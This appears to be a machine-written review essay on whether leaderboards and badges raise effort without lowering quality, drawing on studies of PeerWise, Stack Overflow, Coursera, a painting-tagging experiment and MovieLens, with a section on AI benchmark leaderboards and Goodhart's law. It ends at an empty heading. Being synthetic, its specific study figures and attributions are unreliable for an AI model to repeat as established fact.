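# Do public leaderboards raise effort without lowering quality? Evidence from online courses, fitness apps and AI benchmarks

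## What leaderboards and badges are, and what counts as effort and quality

A public leaderboard ranks people, teams or computer programs by score and shows the ranking to everyone taking part. Online courses use leaderboards to get students to answer more questions, fitness apps use them to get people to walk further, and AI companies compete for places on them. The people who set up leaderboards usually hope for more effort, but whether leaderboards work depends both on whether people do more and on whether what they do is as good as before.

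Effort can rise while quality falls because people have limited time. A student with one free hour who wants to climb a ranking based on answers posted can write ten hasty answers instead of three careful ones. Effort and quality can also rise together, since writing many answers gives the student practice. Counting answers is therefore not enough to tell whether quality rose or fell.

### Game elements outside games

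Leaderboards are a form of gamification, which Deterding, Dixon and colleagues most commonly get cited for defining as "the use of game design elements in non-game contexts" in *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (2011). A language app that awards points for each finished lesson is one example. In *How gamification motivates* (2017), Sailer, Hense and colleagues report an objection from the gamification writer Kevin Werbach that this definition would include even the progress bar in an ordinary computer program, though its designers meant it only as feedback. Sailer and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the game elements to make the activity more game-like. Badges and leaderboards usually meet both definitions.

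A badge is a visible award for reaching a stated threshold. A child who swims twenty-five metres gets a swimming badge, however many other children have one. A badge gives people a goal if they know beforehand how to earn it. It can also be a status symbol, particularly if it is rare.

A leaderboard is a displayed list that ranks participants by score, such as a weekly ranking of friends' steps on a phone. Moving up the list pushes someone else down, but earning a badge does not. Sailer and colleagues report the view that a leaderboard motivates people a few points short of the next place and discourages those at the bottom, and that competition helps most among people of similar ability. If so, an average effect across all participants can hide opposite reactions.

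The ranked metric is the score a leaderboard uses to rank its participants. If a furniture shop ranks its sales staff on a whiteboard, the metric might be the number of sofas each person sold that month. The board would not show the discounts they gave or the sofas customers returned.

Effort is what participants put in. Researchers measure it by counting answers posted, steps walked, submissions made or days active. These counts are rough, since a student who thinks for an hour and posts one answer appears to make less effort than one who posts six in ten minutes. A step leaderboard ranks people by an effort count, while a contest to predict house prices ranks them by accuracy, which the organisers intend as a measure of quality. So "the leaderboard raised scores" can mean that people walked more in one study and that their predictions improved, or at least scored better, in another.

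### Three meanings of quality

Quality is how well the activity serves its purpose, and careful researchers measure it separately from the ranked metric when they can. The word "quality" has at least three different meanings in the research.

One measure of quality is how good each contribution is on average. In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation* (2017), Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues asked volunteers to label abstract paintings with short tags. They counted the tags, and two judges rated from 1 to 3 how well each tag fitted the emotional content of its painting. The leaderboard ranked volunteers by points, and every tag earned 100 points regardless of quality, so the researchers could see separately what happened to the number of tags and to their quality.

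For some purposes, people care about the best result and the average hardly matters. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich argue in *The Best Idea* that for most innovation challenges an organisation would rather have "99 bad ideas and 1 outstanding idea" than 100 merely good ones. In the published version, *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, they object that earlier researchers measured the number of ideas or their average quality, while most organisations want a few great ones. An organisation can throw its bad ideas away, but bad answers on a course forum stay up and students read them.

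Each activity also has an intended outcome, such as learning in a course, health for a walker or a useful model for an AI company. A student can write excellent answers to questions they already understood and learn nothing. Outcomes are also slow and expensive to measure. A website logs the number of answers automatically, but somebody has to set and mark an exam to find out what students learned.

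An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Two groups of students take the same course, each with its own forum. Only one forum has a leaderboard, which ranks students by the number of answers they post. In the forum without a leaderboard, four regulars post one answer each in a week, and a teacher grades the answers 5, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10. In the other forum, four regulars earn the same grades, but the leaderboard also attracts four newcomers, whose answers get 2, 2, 3 and 9. Both groups take a quiz at the end of the week.

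| Measure | Without leaderboard | With leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers posted | 4 | 8 |
| Mean grade of an answer | 6 | 5 |
| Best grade | 7 | 9 |
| Group's mean quiz mark, out of 20 | 14 | 13 |

Three researchers studying the same forum can reach different conclusions: one who counts answers will report that effort doubled, one who averages the grades will report lower quality, and one who looks only at the best answer will report higher quality. The lower average does not imply that anybody wrote worse answers, because the regulars did as well as their counterparts and the newcomers pulled the average down. The quiz marks may be lower because some students believed the bad answers.

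A higher best grade also may not mean better work, because more attempts tend to raise the best grade even when nobody's skill or care has changed. If each answer independently has a one-in-ten chance of being excellent, the chance of at least one excellent answer among *n* is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34% for four answers and 57% for eight.

### Experiments and null results

The simplest way to study a leaderboard is to switch it on and compare participants before and after. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, says in a guide to evaluation methods that this comparison is valid only if the programme was the only thing that changed the outcome over that period. That condition is hard to meet. If a course adds a leaderboard three weeks before the exam, students will submit more answers whether or not the leaderboard has any effect.

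*Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* identifies two weaknesses in simple before-and-after studies. One is outside events of this kind, and the other is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low readings to move back towards normal. If a fitness app offers its leaderboard to people who have just had their least active month, many of them would have walked more the next month anyway.

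In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who sees the leaderboard. The two groups are then alike on average, both in traits researchers can observe, such as age and past activity, and in traits they can't, such as ambition. An outside event, such as an exam, affects both groups equally. If the group with the leaderboard does more, by a margin larger than chance would plausibly produce, the leaderboard caused the difference.

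J-PAL attaches conditions to this as well. The treatment must not spill over to the comparison group, which it might if students in the two groups share a flat and compare scores. Missing data must be missing for the same types of people in both groups. This second condition matters especially for quality, because if a leaderboard drives weak students to quit, the average grade of those who remain goes up. Random assignment also makes the groups of people comparable, but not their individual contributions. Randomising students between the two invented forums would still leave the newcomers' answers in the average.

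If a good trial finds more effort and no statistically significant fall in quality, quality may still have fallen. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, writes that around half of research papers make the mistake of reading non-significant results as showing no effect. A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Unsurprising data fit that assumption, but they may also fit a real effect, especially if the study is small. *Replication of null results* points out that even a study with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size its designers assumed, will miss a real effect of that size one time in five. A study with lower power will miss it more often.

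Halsey's remedy is to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter and then test whether the data rule out anything that large. Say a teacher decides that a drop of less than half a point in the mean grade is of no importance. Two trials, again invented, report the following:

- In the first, the estimated change is −0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.3 to +0.1.
- In the second, the estimated change is −0.3 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +0.3.

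Both intervals include zero, so neither trial found a significant fall. But the first interval rules out a drop of half a point at the usual standard of evidence, while the second leaves open a drop of nearly a whole point. The teacher can therefore say that quality held up only in the first trial. The second is inconclusive, and the teacher would need to collect more data.

This weakness tends to affect quality more than effort. A website logs every answer, while grades depend on judges and vary a good deal between answers. A trial large enough to detect a rise in the number of answers can easily be too small to detect a modest fall in their grades. Researchers could therefore quite often find more effort and no significant loss of quality even if leaderboards lowered quality somewhat.

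### AI benchmarks and AI leaderboards

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a common definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric, which together stand for some task or ability. The dataset contains the questions and the answers that count as right. The metric, often the percentage correct, turns a model's responses into a score.

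An AI leaderboard ranks models by score. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, distinguish two main forms. Static leaderboards rank models on fixed test sets, such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Arena leaderboards rank them by people's votes. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes one example, Chatbot Arena, where users enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer before learning the models' names. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into ratings.

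The competitors are the companies and research groups that build AI models. According to Branford and Kraft, developers who beat the previous best score gain recognition, downloads, citations and public trust. They add that these rewards go increasingly to powerful labs with industry money as competitive models get more expensive to build. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on evaluations such as ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

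Researchers and engineers use benchmark scores to decide what to work on next, businesses use them to choose a model, and journalists cite them as evidence of how far AI has come. Regulators read them too. Branford and Kraft note that the European Union's AI Act requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, which can affect whether a company may put its product on the market.

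For an AI developer, effort is staff time, computing and the number of model versions tried, and outsiders see little of it. The ranked metric is the benchmark score or the rating from votes. Quality is how well the model does the work people want from it, nearly all of which is outside the test. A developer can rise in the ranking by building a better model or by tuning to the metric. Tuning to the metric means doing work that raises the ranked metric more than it raises quality, such as training the model on exercises that closely resemble the test questions.

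### Goodhart's law

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording, quoted in FORRT's open research glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. The economist Charles Goodhart had made a narrower point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his original wording, which says that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something.

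Manheim and Garrabrant think later writers have stretched the term, perhaps until it became ambiguous. They apply it to a metric that can help improve a system but is used so heavily that pushing it further is useless or harmful. By that definition, a target can do real good at first. Ranking the furniture shop's staff by sofas sold may well get them talking to customers before it leads to reckless discounts. How long the good phase lasts depends on how easily participants can raise the number without doing the job, and step counts and published test questions differ greatly in this respect.

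## Badges in two online courses

If a website offers a badge for answering fifty questions, a student can earn it by thinking about each question or just by guessing.

PeerWise is a website where students write multiple-choice questions for their classmates and answer each other's. Denny (2013), in *The effect of virtual achievements on student engagement*, tested badges on the site with a class of more than 1,000 students over four weeks in March 2012. Every student had to write one question and answer twenty as coursework. Only a randomly chosen half of the class could see and earn badges.

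Denny's *Do badges work?* reports that students with badges submitted 22% more answers than those without. They were ahead on all but one day of the trial and used the site on significantly more days. The class submitted almost 100,000 answers, so if the two halves were equal in size, the students with badges submitted about 55,000 and the others about 45,000. The students with badges were no less accurate.

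The badges had no effect on the number of questions students wrote. The class wrote about 2,600 in total, well above the required one per student, so some students were willing to do more than the minimum.

One possible reason is that the two activities had different kinds of badge. Denny sorts the badges using a scheme from Antin and Churchill (2011), who argue that badges can set goals, teach people what a site is for, build a reputation, confer status and mark membership of a group. Most of the PeerWise badges for answering questions set goals. To earn "Obsessed", for example, a student had to answer a handful of questions correctly on each of ten consecutive days, which only about one in 200 managed. Most of the badges for writing questions concerned reputation. "Good question author" required at least five "excellent" ratings from other students on a single question. Students had more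 control over how often they answered questions than over how others rated the questions they wrote.

Writing a question also takes much longer than answering one, which could explain the result equally well. Denny switched all the badges on or off together, so the trial cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The accuracy result suggests that badges didn't lead to much more guessing. With almost 100,000 answers, a large fall in accuracy would probably have shown up, although a small one might not have. It is weaker evidence about learning, since students choose which questions to answer and can keep their accuracy up by choosing easy ones. Students in the two halves of the class could also talk to each other. A student who heard about badges and couldn't find any might have lost interest, which would exaggerate the 22%.

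The students Denny surveyed disagreed about the badges. One was pleased to be the first to get "Obsessed", while another ignored badges because they did not count towards the grade. Some said that the badges motivated them only at the start, so four weeks may be too short to show how long the effect lasts.

### Effort near a badge's threshold

The best-known evidence on how goal-setting badges work comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013), Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues studied two badges for voting on other people's contributions. Users earned "Civic Duty" with 300 votes on questions or answers, and "Electorate" with 600 votes on questions. Electorate also had a condition on the mix of votes, but nearly all users met it anyway. The site showed users how many votes they still needed.

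The researchers aligned users' records by the day each person earned the badge (day 0), then averaged them. Voting rose substantially before day 0 and fell almost immediately after it to near its earlier level. Users asked and answered questions at about the same rate throughout. But they voted less on answers before earning the Electorate badge, so some of their extra votes on questions replaced votes on answers. The rest of the extra voting took time they would otherwise have spent off the site.

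Anderson and colleagues call this steering, and they have a model of why it happens. Each user has a preferred mix of activities, *p*, which includes everything they do away from the site. At each step the user chooses an actual mix, *x*. In simplified notation, the user's total expected benefit is

U(a) = B(a) + θ · E[U(next a)] − g(x, p)

Here *a* is the record of what the user has done so far, and B(a) is the value of the badges earned. The term E[U(next a)] is the expected benefit after one more action, and θ is the probability that the user stays to take it. The last term, g(x, p), is the penalty for departing from the preferred mix.

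In the model, a user who already has the last badge gains nothing by departing from *p*, so they go back to it. A user who is one vote short gains the full value of the badge from the next vote, so it is worth departing far from *p*. A user who is 300 votes short might leave the site before earning the badge, which makes it worth less to them today. The badge's effect on behavior therefore grows as the user approaches the threshold and disappears once they cross it.

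Based on the model, designers should also set badge thresholds surprisingly high. In one simulation, users took an average of 100 actions before leaving, and only five would have been of the rewarded type without a badge. The badge had the most effect when its threshold was 75. Two badges worked best when they had equal value and were spaced roughly evenly, because users who had earned the first then had a reason to continue.

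Later work on the same site suggests that the averages can be misleading. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, point out that aligning users' records on the day they earn a badge creates a spike even if nobody cares about badges. For example, a user who ignores badges might cast ten votes on a random half of all days and none on the others, averaging five a day. This user can cross a badge's threshold only on a voting day, so the data will always show ten votes on the day of the badge, twice the average.

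Hoernle and colleagues prove that if the threshold is high and daily counts are independent, the expected count on the day a user earns the badge is the user's mean daily count plus the variance divided by the mean. In the example, that is 5 + 25/5 = 10.

They then fitted a model that allows for this to 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019. About 21% steered strongly, and their voting dropped close to zero after the badge, whereas the earlier study described a return to normal. About 42% did not change their behaviour. The remaining 37% fell in between, and the researchers admit that their model does not describe them well. Of 70 Stack Overflow users who answered a survey, 24% gave badges as one of their reasons for taking part.

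Steering can still matter to the site. Electorate winners were only 0.18% of the people who voted, but they cast 38.4% of all votes, so a fifth of them can noticeably change the total. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020), another study of Stack Overflow, the amount of steering also depended on the type of user. Bornfeld and Rafaeli's *Gamifying with badges* provides some evidence that avoids the artificial spike. It examined the launches of 22 new badges on three question-and-answer sites and found that most had the desired effect. Its comparison starts from the launch date, which does not depend on when any user crosses a threshold, although other events around that date could still have affected activity.

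### Coursera's forum badges

Coursera, which hosts university courses online, wanted students to use its forums more. The researchers who ran the first Stack Overflow study designed badges for the third run of Coursera's Machine Learning course, which started in April 2013 and had almost 113,000 registered students. *Engaging with Massive Online Courses* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2014) describes the design and the results. Students could earn badges only for forum activity, not for watching lectures or handing in assignments.

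The designers treated different activities differently:

- **Reading and voting.** Students earned cumulative badges for reading a certain number of threads and for casting a certain number of votes. The badges came in bronze, silver, gold and diamond, with rising thresholds, in line with the model's advice to use several spaced badges. Students had to wait a short time between votes, so that they could not click through a page at random.
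- **Writing.** There was no cumulative badge for writing posts or starting threads, because the designers did not want students to write poor posts just to win one. Writers instead needed votes from other students. They could earn a badge when a single post or thread received enough up-votes, or by writing several "good" ones, meaning ones with at least three up-votes.
- **One-off badges.** Students got a welcome badge on joining, and could earn others for taking part early or for being active in every week of the course.

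Anderson and colleagues compared this run with the two previous ones, which had no badges. The share of students who voted at least 100 times, among those who voted at all, rose tenfold. So did the share of readers who opened at least 100 threads. The distributions of posts and comments per student hardly changed, and for posts the third run differed from the second about as much as the second had from the first.

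Posts per registered student rose only from about 0.26 in the second run to 0.29 in the third. The total number of posts doubled, from 15,763 to 32,200, but registrations nearly doubled as well.

Nobody randomised students between course runs, so this is a before-and-after comparison. The researchers acknowledge that something else could have caused the increase, but they have a good argument that the badges mattered. The two earlier runs were almost identical, and in the third run activity rose a great deal where there were cumulative badges and hardly at all elsewhere. Any other explanation has to account for both facts. A forum with twice as many posts gives students more to read and vote on, which could explain some of the rise, but doubling the posts seems unlikely to have multiplied the share of heavy readers by ten.

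The evidence on quality is weaker. Posts received about as many votes each as in earlier runs, perhaps slightly more, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that by this measure quality did not suffer. But the badges rewarded voting, so they could inflate this measure directly. If students voted more freely, somewhat worse posts could collect as many votes as before.

On Stack Overflow, users voted significantly more positively on questions before they earned the Electorate badge than afterwards. Anderson and colleagues mention this as a reason to study how badges affect the quality of actions as well as their number. People chasing the badge may have up-voted without much thought, though a change in the questions they saw could also explain the difference.

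Reply patterns are another hint. In the first two runs of the Machine Learning course, the second person to post in a thread tended to have a much better course grade than the person who started it, as a teacher would hope. In the third run, the second poster was typically an extremely active forum user, but the grade difference was smaller. Anderson and colleagues suggest that students looking for badges may have rushed to reply to new threads. Their replies may still have been good, but the voting data cannot show whether they were.

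### The display experiment

The same course also included a randomised experiment on how prominently to show the badges. Every student could earn the same badges at the same thresholds. Anderson and colleagues tested three changes to the display and assigned each one independently, creating eight groups that covered every combination.

The researchers measured each student's total forum actions, counting posts and views. A few students accounted for a large share of these actions, so comparing averages would have depended heavily on which group those students happened to be in. The researchers instead ranked all students by activity and tested whether those with each display tended to rank higher.

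| Display | What students with it saw | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Top byline | A count of their own badges at the top of the page | 0.095 |
| Thread byline | Each author's badge count beside their name on forum posts | 0.095 |
| Badge ladder | Badges they could still earn, with the conditions, and a message after each win saying how many more actions the next level required | 0.036 |

Only the badge ladder had a significant effect at the 5% level. That fits the PeerWise result and the Stack Overflow model, since the ladder shows students exactly how far away the next goal is. The evidence is weaker for the two bylines, which were meant to make students' badges more visible, one to the students themselves and the other to everyone.

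Even the ladder result is not very strong by itself. If none of the displays had any effect, three independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.036 or lower about one time in ten. But all three values are fairly low, and Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives a joint p-value of about 0.013. It is therefore reasonable to think that at least one display made a difference, though it is less clear which. The p-values also do not measure how much extra activity a course designer should expect.

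Every group had badges, so the experiment cannot show how having badges compares with having none. It also provides no evidence about quality, because opening a thread counted as much as writing a careful answer.

### Rewarding the amount people write

The results from these two courses suggest that badges can be safe for quality when designers are careful about what they count, but they don't show that badges in general raise effort without harming quality. Coursera's designers expected volume badges to produce bad posts, so they didn't offer any for posting. They rewarded volume in reading and voting, where a careless student does relatively little damage. PeerWise had a similar division, with goals mainly for answering questions and ratings mainly for writing them. The results don't show how volume badges for posting would have affected the quality of Coursera's posts.

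*Behavioral Mechanisms Prompted by Badges* (Mutter and Kundisch, 2014) comes closer to that test. It tracks 5,828 users of a German question-and-answer site over 462 days in 2007 and 2008. Users collected points towards a series of 20 badges, from "Beginner" to "Albert Einstein". A question earned two points once someone answered it, and up to two more if somebody rated it helpful and the asker rated the answers. Answers earned between 0 and 25 points. The asker could mark an answer as top, helpful or not helpful, and a top answer earned three times as many points as a helpful one. The system therefore rewarded both quantity and quality, though a short and mediocre question could still earn points.

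The researchers compared each user's activity around the day of a new badge with that user's activity at other times. They measured quality by the length and ratings of contributions.

| Change from the user's usual level | Five days before | Day of the badge | Day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per day | +80% | +137% | +94% |
| Questions per day | +81% | +311% | +106% |
| Top ratings per answer | −4.4% | −3.8% | −3.6% |
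| Helpful votes per answer | −12.3% | −12.2% | −10.1% |
| Characters per answer | −1.9% | −3.3% | −1.7% (n.s.) |
| Helpful votes per question | −16.6% | −0.6% (n.s.) | −7.7% (n.s.) |
| Characters per question | −4.5% | −8.4% | −3.7% |

*n.s. = not statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Mutter and Kundisch conclude that quantity rises substantially near a badge while quality falls only slightly. For answers, the total amount of useful material still rises. On the day of the badge, users gave about 2.37 times as many answers as usual, and each received about 0.88 times as many helpful votes, so the total number of helpful votes roughly doubled. Readers will benefit if the site shows them only the best answers to a question, but may not if they have to read all of them.

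It is less clear that badges caused the fall in quality. On the day after a badge, when users no longer needed points for it, they were still giving 94% more answers than usual, and their ratings had barely recovered. People probably tend to cross thresholds during busy spells, when they may write slightly worse answers with or without a badge. Hoernle and colleagues also list this study among those whose results the artificial spike may have inflated. The best sign of corner-cutting is that the length of questions fell most on the day of the badge, when the number of questions jumped. But helpful votes per question were almost normal that day, so the shorter questions may have been no worse.

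A designer worried about quality can make it a condition of earning a badge. Peiris, Galster and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Gamification on Engagement and Learning in Video-Based Platforms*, did this with first-year engineering students in New Zealand, who watched videos about giving presentations and commented on them. Five of the ten badges required high-quality comments. The researchers compared 223 students who had badges in 2024 with 645 who had none in 2023. Students with badges wrote an average of 25 comments, 19 of them high-quality, compared with 12 and 7 for students without badges. The share of high-quality comments rose from about 54% to 76%.

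This result is encouraging, but the researchers did not randomise, and the 2024 students started out knowing less about presentations, scoring 11.6 on the first test against 14.0 in 2023. Their scores then improved by 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 in 2023, but the difference was not statistically significant. Peiris and colleagues nevertheless argue that badges helped students learn. Within the 2024 group, students with more badges wrote more high-quality comments, and those who wrote more such comments did better on the final test. Half the badges are awards for high-quality comments, so the first link is close to automatic. The second could arise because keener students write better comments and also learn more.

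Making badges depend on skill does not always change what students do. *Applying Gamification to Undergraduate Accounting Education* (Scanlan, 2023) compared badges for participation with badges for skill in an accounting course where the leaderboard stayed the same, and found no significant differences in motivation, engagement or academic performance. Some students enjoyed the recognition from their instructor, while others saw no value in the badges.

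## Leaderboards for tagging images and rating films

Like a badge, a leaderboard gives people a target, but it also compares them with other people. To separate the two effects, Mekler and colleagues studied people tagging paintings, giving one group a leaderboard and another the same targets without any rivals.

The researchers recruited volunteers from a university database, and the only payment was a raffle for five $50 gift coupons. The 273 people who finished the task each tagged 15 paintings, after seeing each one for five seconds. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the site. One had no game elements. Another had a points counter, which went up by 100 with every tag. A third added a progress bar, with new levels at 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 points. The leaderboard version had no levels but listed four rivals with exactly those scores. Participants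 did not know that the researchers had invented the rivals.

Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

| Version | People | Tags per person | Tag quality (1 to 3) | Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game element | 68 | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points | 75 | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
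| Levels | 65 | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Leaderboard | 65 | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |

*Each average combines two personality types that the researchers reported separately.*

People with the leaderboard wrote 39% more tags than people with no game element. Points alone raised the number by 19%, significantly less than either levels or the leaderboard did.

### Targets and rivals

The levels and leaderboard groups wrote almost the same number of tags. Both had the same four targets, but only the leaderboard group had rivals, so clear targets may produce much of the effect that people usually credit to competition.

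This would fit goal-setting theory, a long-established theory in work psychology, which holds that people achieve more with a specific and difficult goal than when told to do their best. Mekler (2014), in *Gamification Considered Harmful?*, similarly describes points, levels and leaderboards as progress indicators that guide people's performance. Coursera's badge ladder, which showed students how many more actions they needed, may have worked the same way.

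Rivals may still matter, though. Going by the published averages and standard deviations, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the leaderboard and levels runs from about −6 to +11 tags, so the rivals could have added as many tags as the points counter did. The rivals were also strangers whose scores never changed, and losing to a classmate or a friend might matter more.

Landers, Bauer and Callan tested the goal-setting explanation more directly, in an experiment described in NeoAcademic's *Gamification Works a Lot Like Goal-Setting* (2015). They assigned people to five groups for a brainstorming task. They told one group to do its best and gave three others an easy, a difficult or a nearly impossible goal. The fifth group had no assigned goal but saw a leaderboard whose scores matched those three goals, with the nearly impossible one at the top. The leaderboard group did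 about as well as the groups with difficult and nearly impossible goals.

The leaderboard's effect depended more on whether people took it seriously. Those who thought its scores were worth pursuing did better than the group with the impossible goal, while those who didn't did worse. But the researchers could not assign people to care about a leaderboard, and people who care may work harder at brainstorming anyway.

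Kratochvíl, Šaradín Lebedíková and colleagues (2025), in *Gamified goal-setting*, repeated and extended this experiment in two studies with 12-minute tasks. Leaderboards again increased how much people did, and the researchers found no effect on accuracy. People with a leaderboard also judged their own performance more accurately than people with an easy or an impossible goal. This may be because several scores give people more information about how they are doing than a single target does.

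*Competitiveness and Goal Setting in Gamification* (Garcia, Jha and colleagues, 2017) found that competitiveness and gamification each affected performance, but the effect of gamification, relative to ordinary goal setting, did not depend on how competitive a person was. If leaderboards worked mainly through rivalry, competitive people should respond to them more strongly, so this result is evidence against that explanation. The evidence is modest because studies usually need many more people to detect a difference between two effects than to detect either effect alone.

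Goal setting also does not easily explain why points worked at all. The points counter had no target, yet people with it wrote ten more tags than people without it. *Gamification Absolved?*, a commentary on an earlier report of the Mekler experiment, suggests that they may have set their own goals. They may also have liked seeing their actions change an on-screen number, or been curious about what would happen at some round score.

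### The quality of the tags

The average tag was about as good with the leaderboard as without it, even though participants could have moved up the rankings by typing whatever came into their heads. This result also passes the kind of test that Halsey recommends. The 90% confidence interval for the change in quality, again calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.08 to +0.05, which rules out a fall of a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 3.

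However, quality was low in every group. A group would average 1.4 if four tags in five got the lowest possible rating and the fifth got the highest. The leaderboard therefore had little room to lower quality, and it might do more harm in a task that people normally do well. Mekler and colleagues point out that the task was also unusual because there is no obviously correct description of the emotions in an abstract painting. Participants may not have known what a good tag was, and the site gave them no feedback on the quality of their tags.

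The researchers also removed nonsensical tags, and articles such as "the", before the judges rated the rest. If the leaderboard had encouraged people to type rubbish, the ratings would therefore have missed some of it. However, according to *Gamification Absolved?*, the share of nonsensical tags in the earlier report, which covered 295 people, was significantly lower with game elements than without them.

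People who wrote more tags tended to write worse ones, with a correlation of −0.38. This does not show that writing more tags makes them worse, or that a leaderboard must eventually lower quality, because the researchers did not choose who would write many tags and who would write few. Careless people might type a lot of obvious words with or without a leaderboard, while more careful people type a few good ones. The relationship also appeared in all four groups, including the one with no game element, so the leaderboard did not create it.

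Random assignment provides a better test, because the leaderboard did cause people to write more tags. If each extra tag lowered a person's average quality by as much as the correlation implies, the leaderboard group's 21 extra tags should have lowered its average by roughly 0.07. The actual difference was 0.02. A fall of 0.07 is within the margin of error, so a trade-off of that size is possible, but the best estimate is that the leaderboard produced more tags with very little loss of quality.

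### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, while extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate outcome such as money or approval. Critics of gamification worry that extrinsic motivation can displace intrinsic motivation. In many experiments, people who expected a prize for an interesting task were less interested in it afterwards, which psychologists call the undermining effect.

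A common explanation comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent, free to choose their actions, and connected to others. A reward that seems controlling threatens the feeling of choice and so reduces intrinsic motivation. Telling people they are doing well can increase intrinsic motivation, as long as the feedback doesn't feel controlling. A leaderboard could plausibly have either effect. A manager who demands that everyone reach the top half of a leaderboard is using it to control people, while a runner who checks a list of times may just want to know how fast they are.

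If leaderboards undermined intrinsic motivation, quality might fall later even if it held up at first. Mekler and colleagues cite a review of forty years of research, which found that extrinsic incentives strongly predicted how much people do, while intrinsic motivation was more closely associated with how well they do it.

In the painting experiment, none of the game elements significantly changed people's intrinsic motivation or sense of competence, although Mekler and colleagues had expected both to rise. They conclude that the game elements worked as extrinsic incentives, which increased quantity without making the task more interesting.

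*Gamification Absolved?* disputes this interpretation. A high score brought participants no money and very little social pressure, so it is unclear what the extrinsic reward was. The commentary instead proposes goal setting as the explanation, which psychologists treat as a separate process. A person can try to reach 60 tags without enjoying the task or expecting anything in return.

The commentary also argues that the experiment was a weak test of the undermining effect. The researchers had avoided words such as "must" and "should", and most participants could easily beat the lowest rivals, so the leaderboard probably felt like encouragement. Earlier studies found the effect more strongly in what people did with their free time than in what they reported on questionnaires, so a better test would check whether people carry on tagging once they are free to stop. The session lasted about 22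 minutes, which is also too short to show whether people get tired of a leaderboard.

### Choosing whom to rank people against

Everyone in the leaderboard group had the same four rivals, but the designers of a real website must choose who appears on each user's list, and this choice can change how much people do. Leung (2018), in *How do one's peers on a leaderboard affect oneself?*, tested this on MovieLens, a site that recommends films based on its users' ratings and tags. Leung preregistered the experiment, meaning he publicly recorded the design in advance, which makes it harder to test many things and report only those that worked.

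The site first emailed about 14,000 users to encourage them to rate and tag films, without mentioning a leaderboard. Two weeks later it introduced leaderboards to the roughly 1,700 who had logged in since. Users earned one point for each rating or tag, or three if the film had fewer than 40 ratings. They also earned three points for adding a new film. Each user saw only their own group's ranking, with invented names for everyone else.

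Leung put users into groups of 10, 20 or 50. The groups also differed in how active their members were and how spread out the members' scores were. Among users with the same past activity, assignment to a group was random.

The effects on users' contributions over the next four weeks depended on the size of the group:

| Change in the rest of the group | Groups of 10 | Groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|
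| Average score one point higher | +4.9% | −12.3% |
| Standard deviation of scores one point higher | −3.5% | +6.0% |

More active rivals encouraged people in small groups and discouraged them in large ones. Larger gaps between scores did the opposite. Group size alone made no difference, although some designers recommend small leaderboards because the top is easier to reach.

The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. Taken literally, the estimates imply that raising the average score in a group of 50 by ten points would reduce a user's contribution by more than the average user contributes in total. A few very active users accounted for much of the activity, which makes averages unstable, though Leung got similar results after removing the top five contributors.

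Leung's tentative explanation is again about goals. A group of 10 fits on one screen, so users can see the leader and may try to catch up, but they give up if the leader is too far ahead. In a group of 50, users are more likely to look at the person just above them, and a somewhat larger gap gives them a harder goal that they can still reach. In a survey after the experiment, 66% of respondents in groups of 10 said they compared themselves with the leader, compared with 22% in groups of 50. But only about 30% of users responded.

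The site also broke ties at random, which created a small second experiment on rank. Among users ranked 2nd to 10th, those who lost a tie contributed 10% more over the next 24 hours than those who won one, but among users ranked 11th to 50th, those who lost contributed 8% less. This is evidence that rank can affect contributions even when two people have done the same amount. The result depends somewhat on the choice of cutoff, because Leung found no significant effect when he split users into the top and bottom halves of their groups.

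Everyone had a leaderboard, so the experiment provides much weaker evidence on whether leaderboards raise effort at all. Total contributions were 22% higher in the two weeks after the leaderboards appeared than in the two weeks after the first email. Leung thinks this may be an underestimate because people tire of repeated emails, but it is only a before-and-after comparison.

Leung checked the quality of 300 tags, 200 of them from the ten most active users, who had the most points to gain from careless tagging. About a dozen tags were questionable and only one was obviously wrong. This result is reassuring, but there was no similar check on tags from before the leaderboard. Ratings are harder to check, because nobody can tell from a rating whether the user has seen the film. After the leaderboards appeared, people added more tags but slightly fewer ratings. A user can give a film several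 tags but only one rating, so tags may have been an easier source of points. Badge-seekers on Stack Overflow switched between activities in a similar way.

### Paid image annotators

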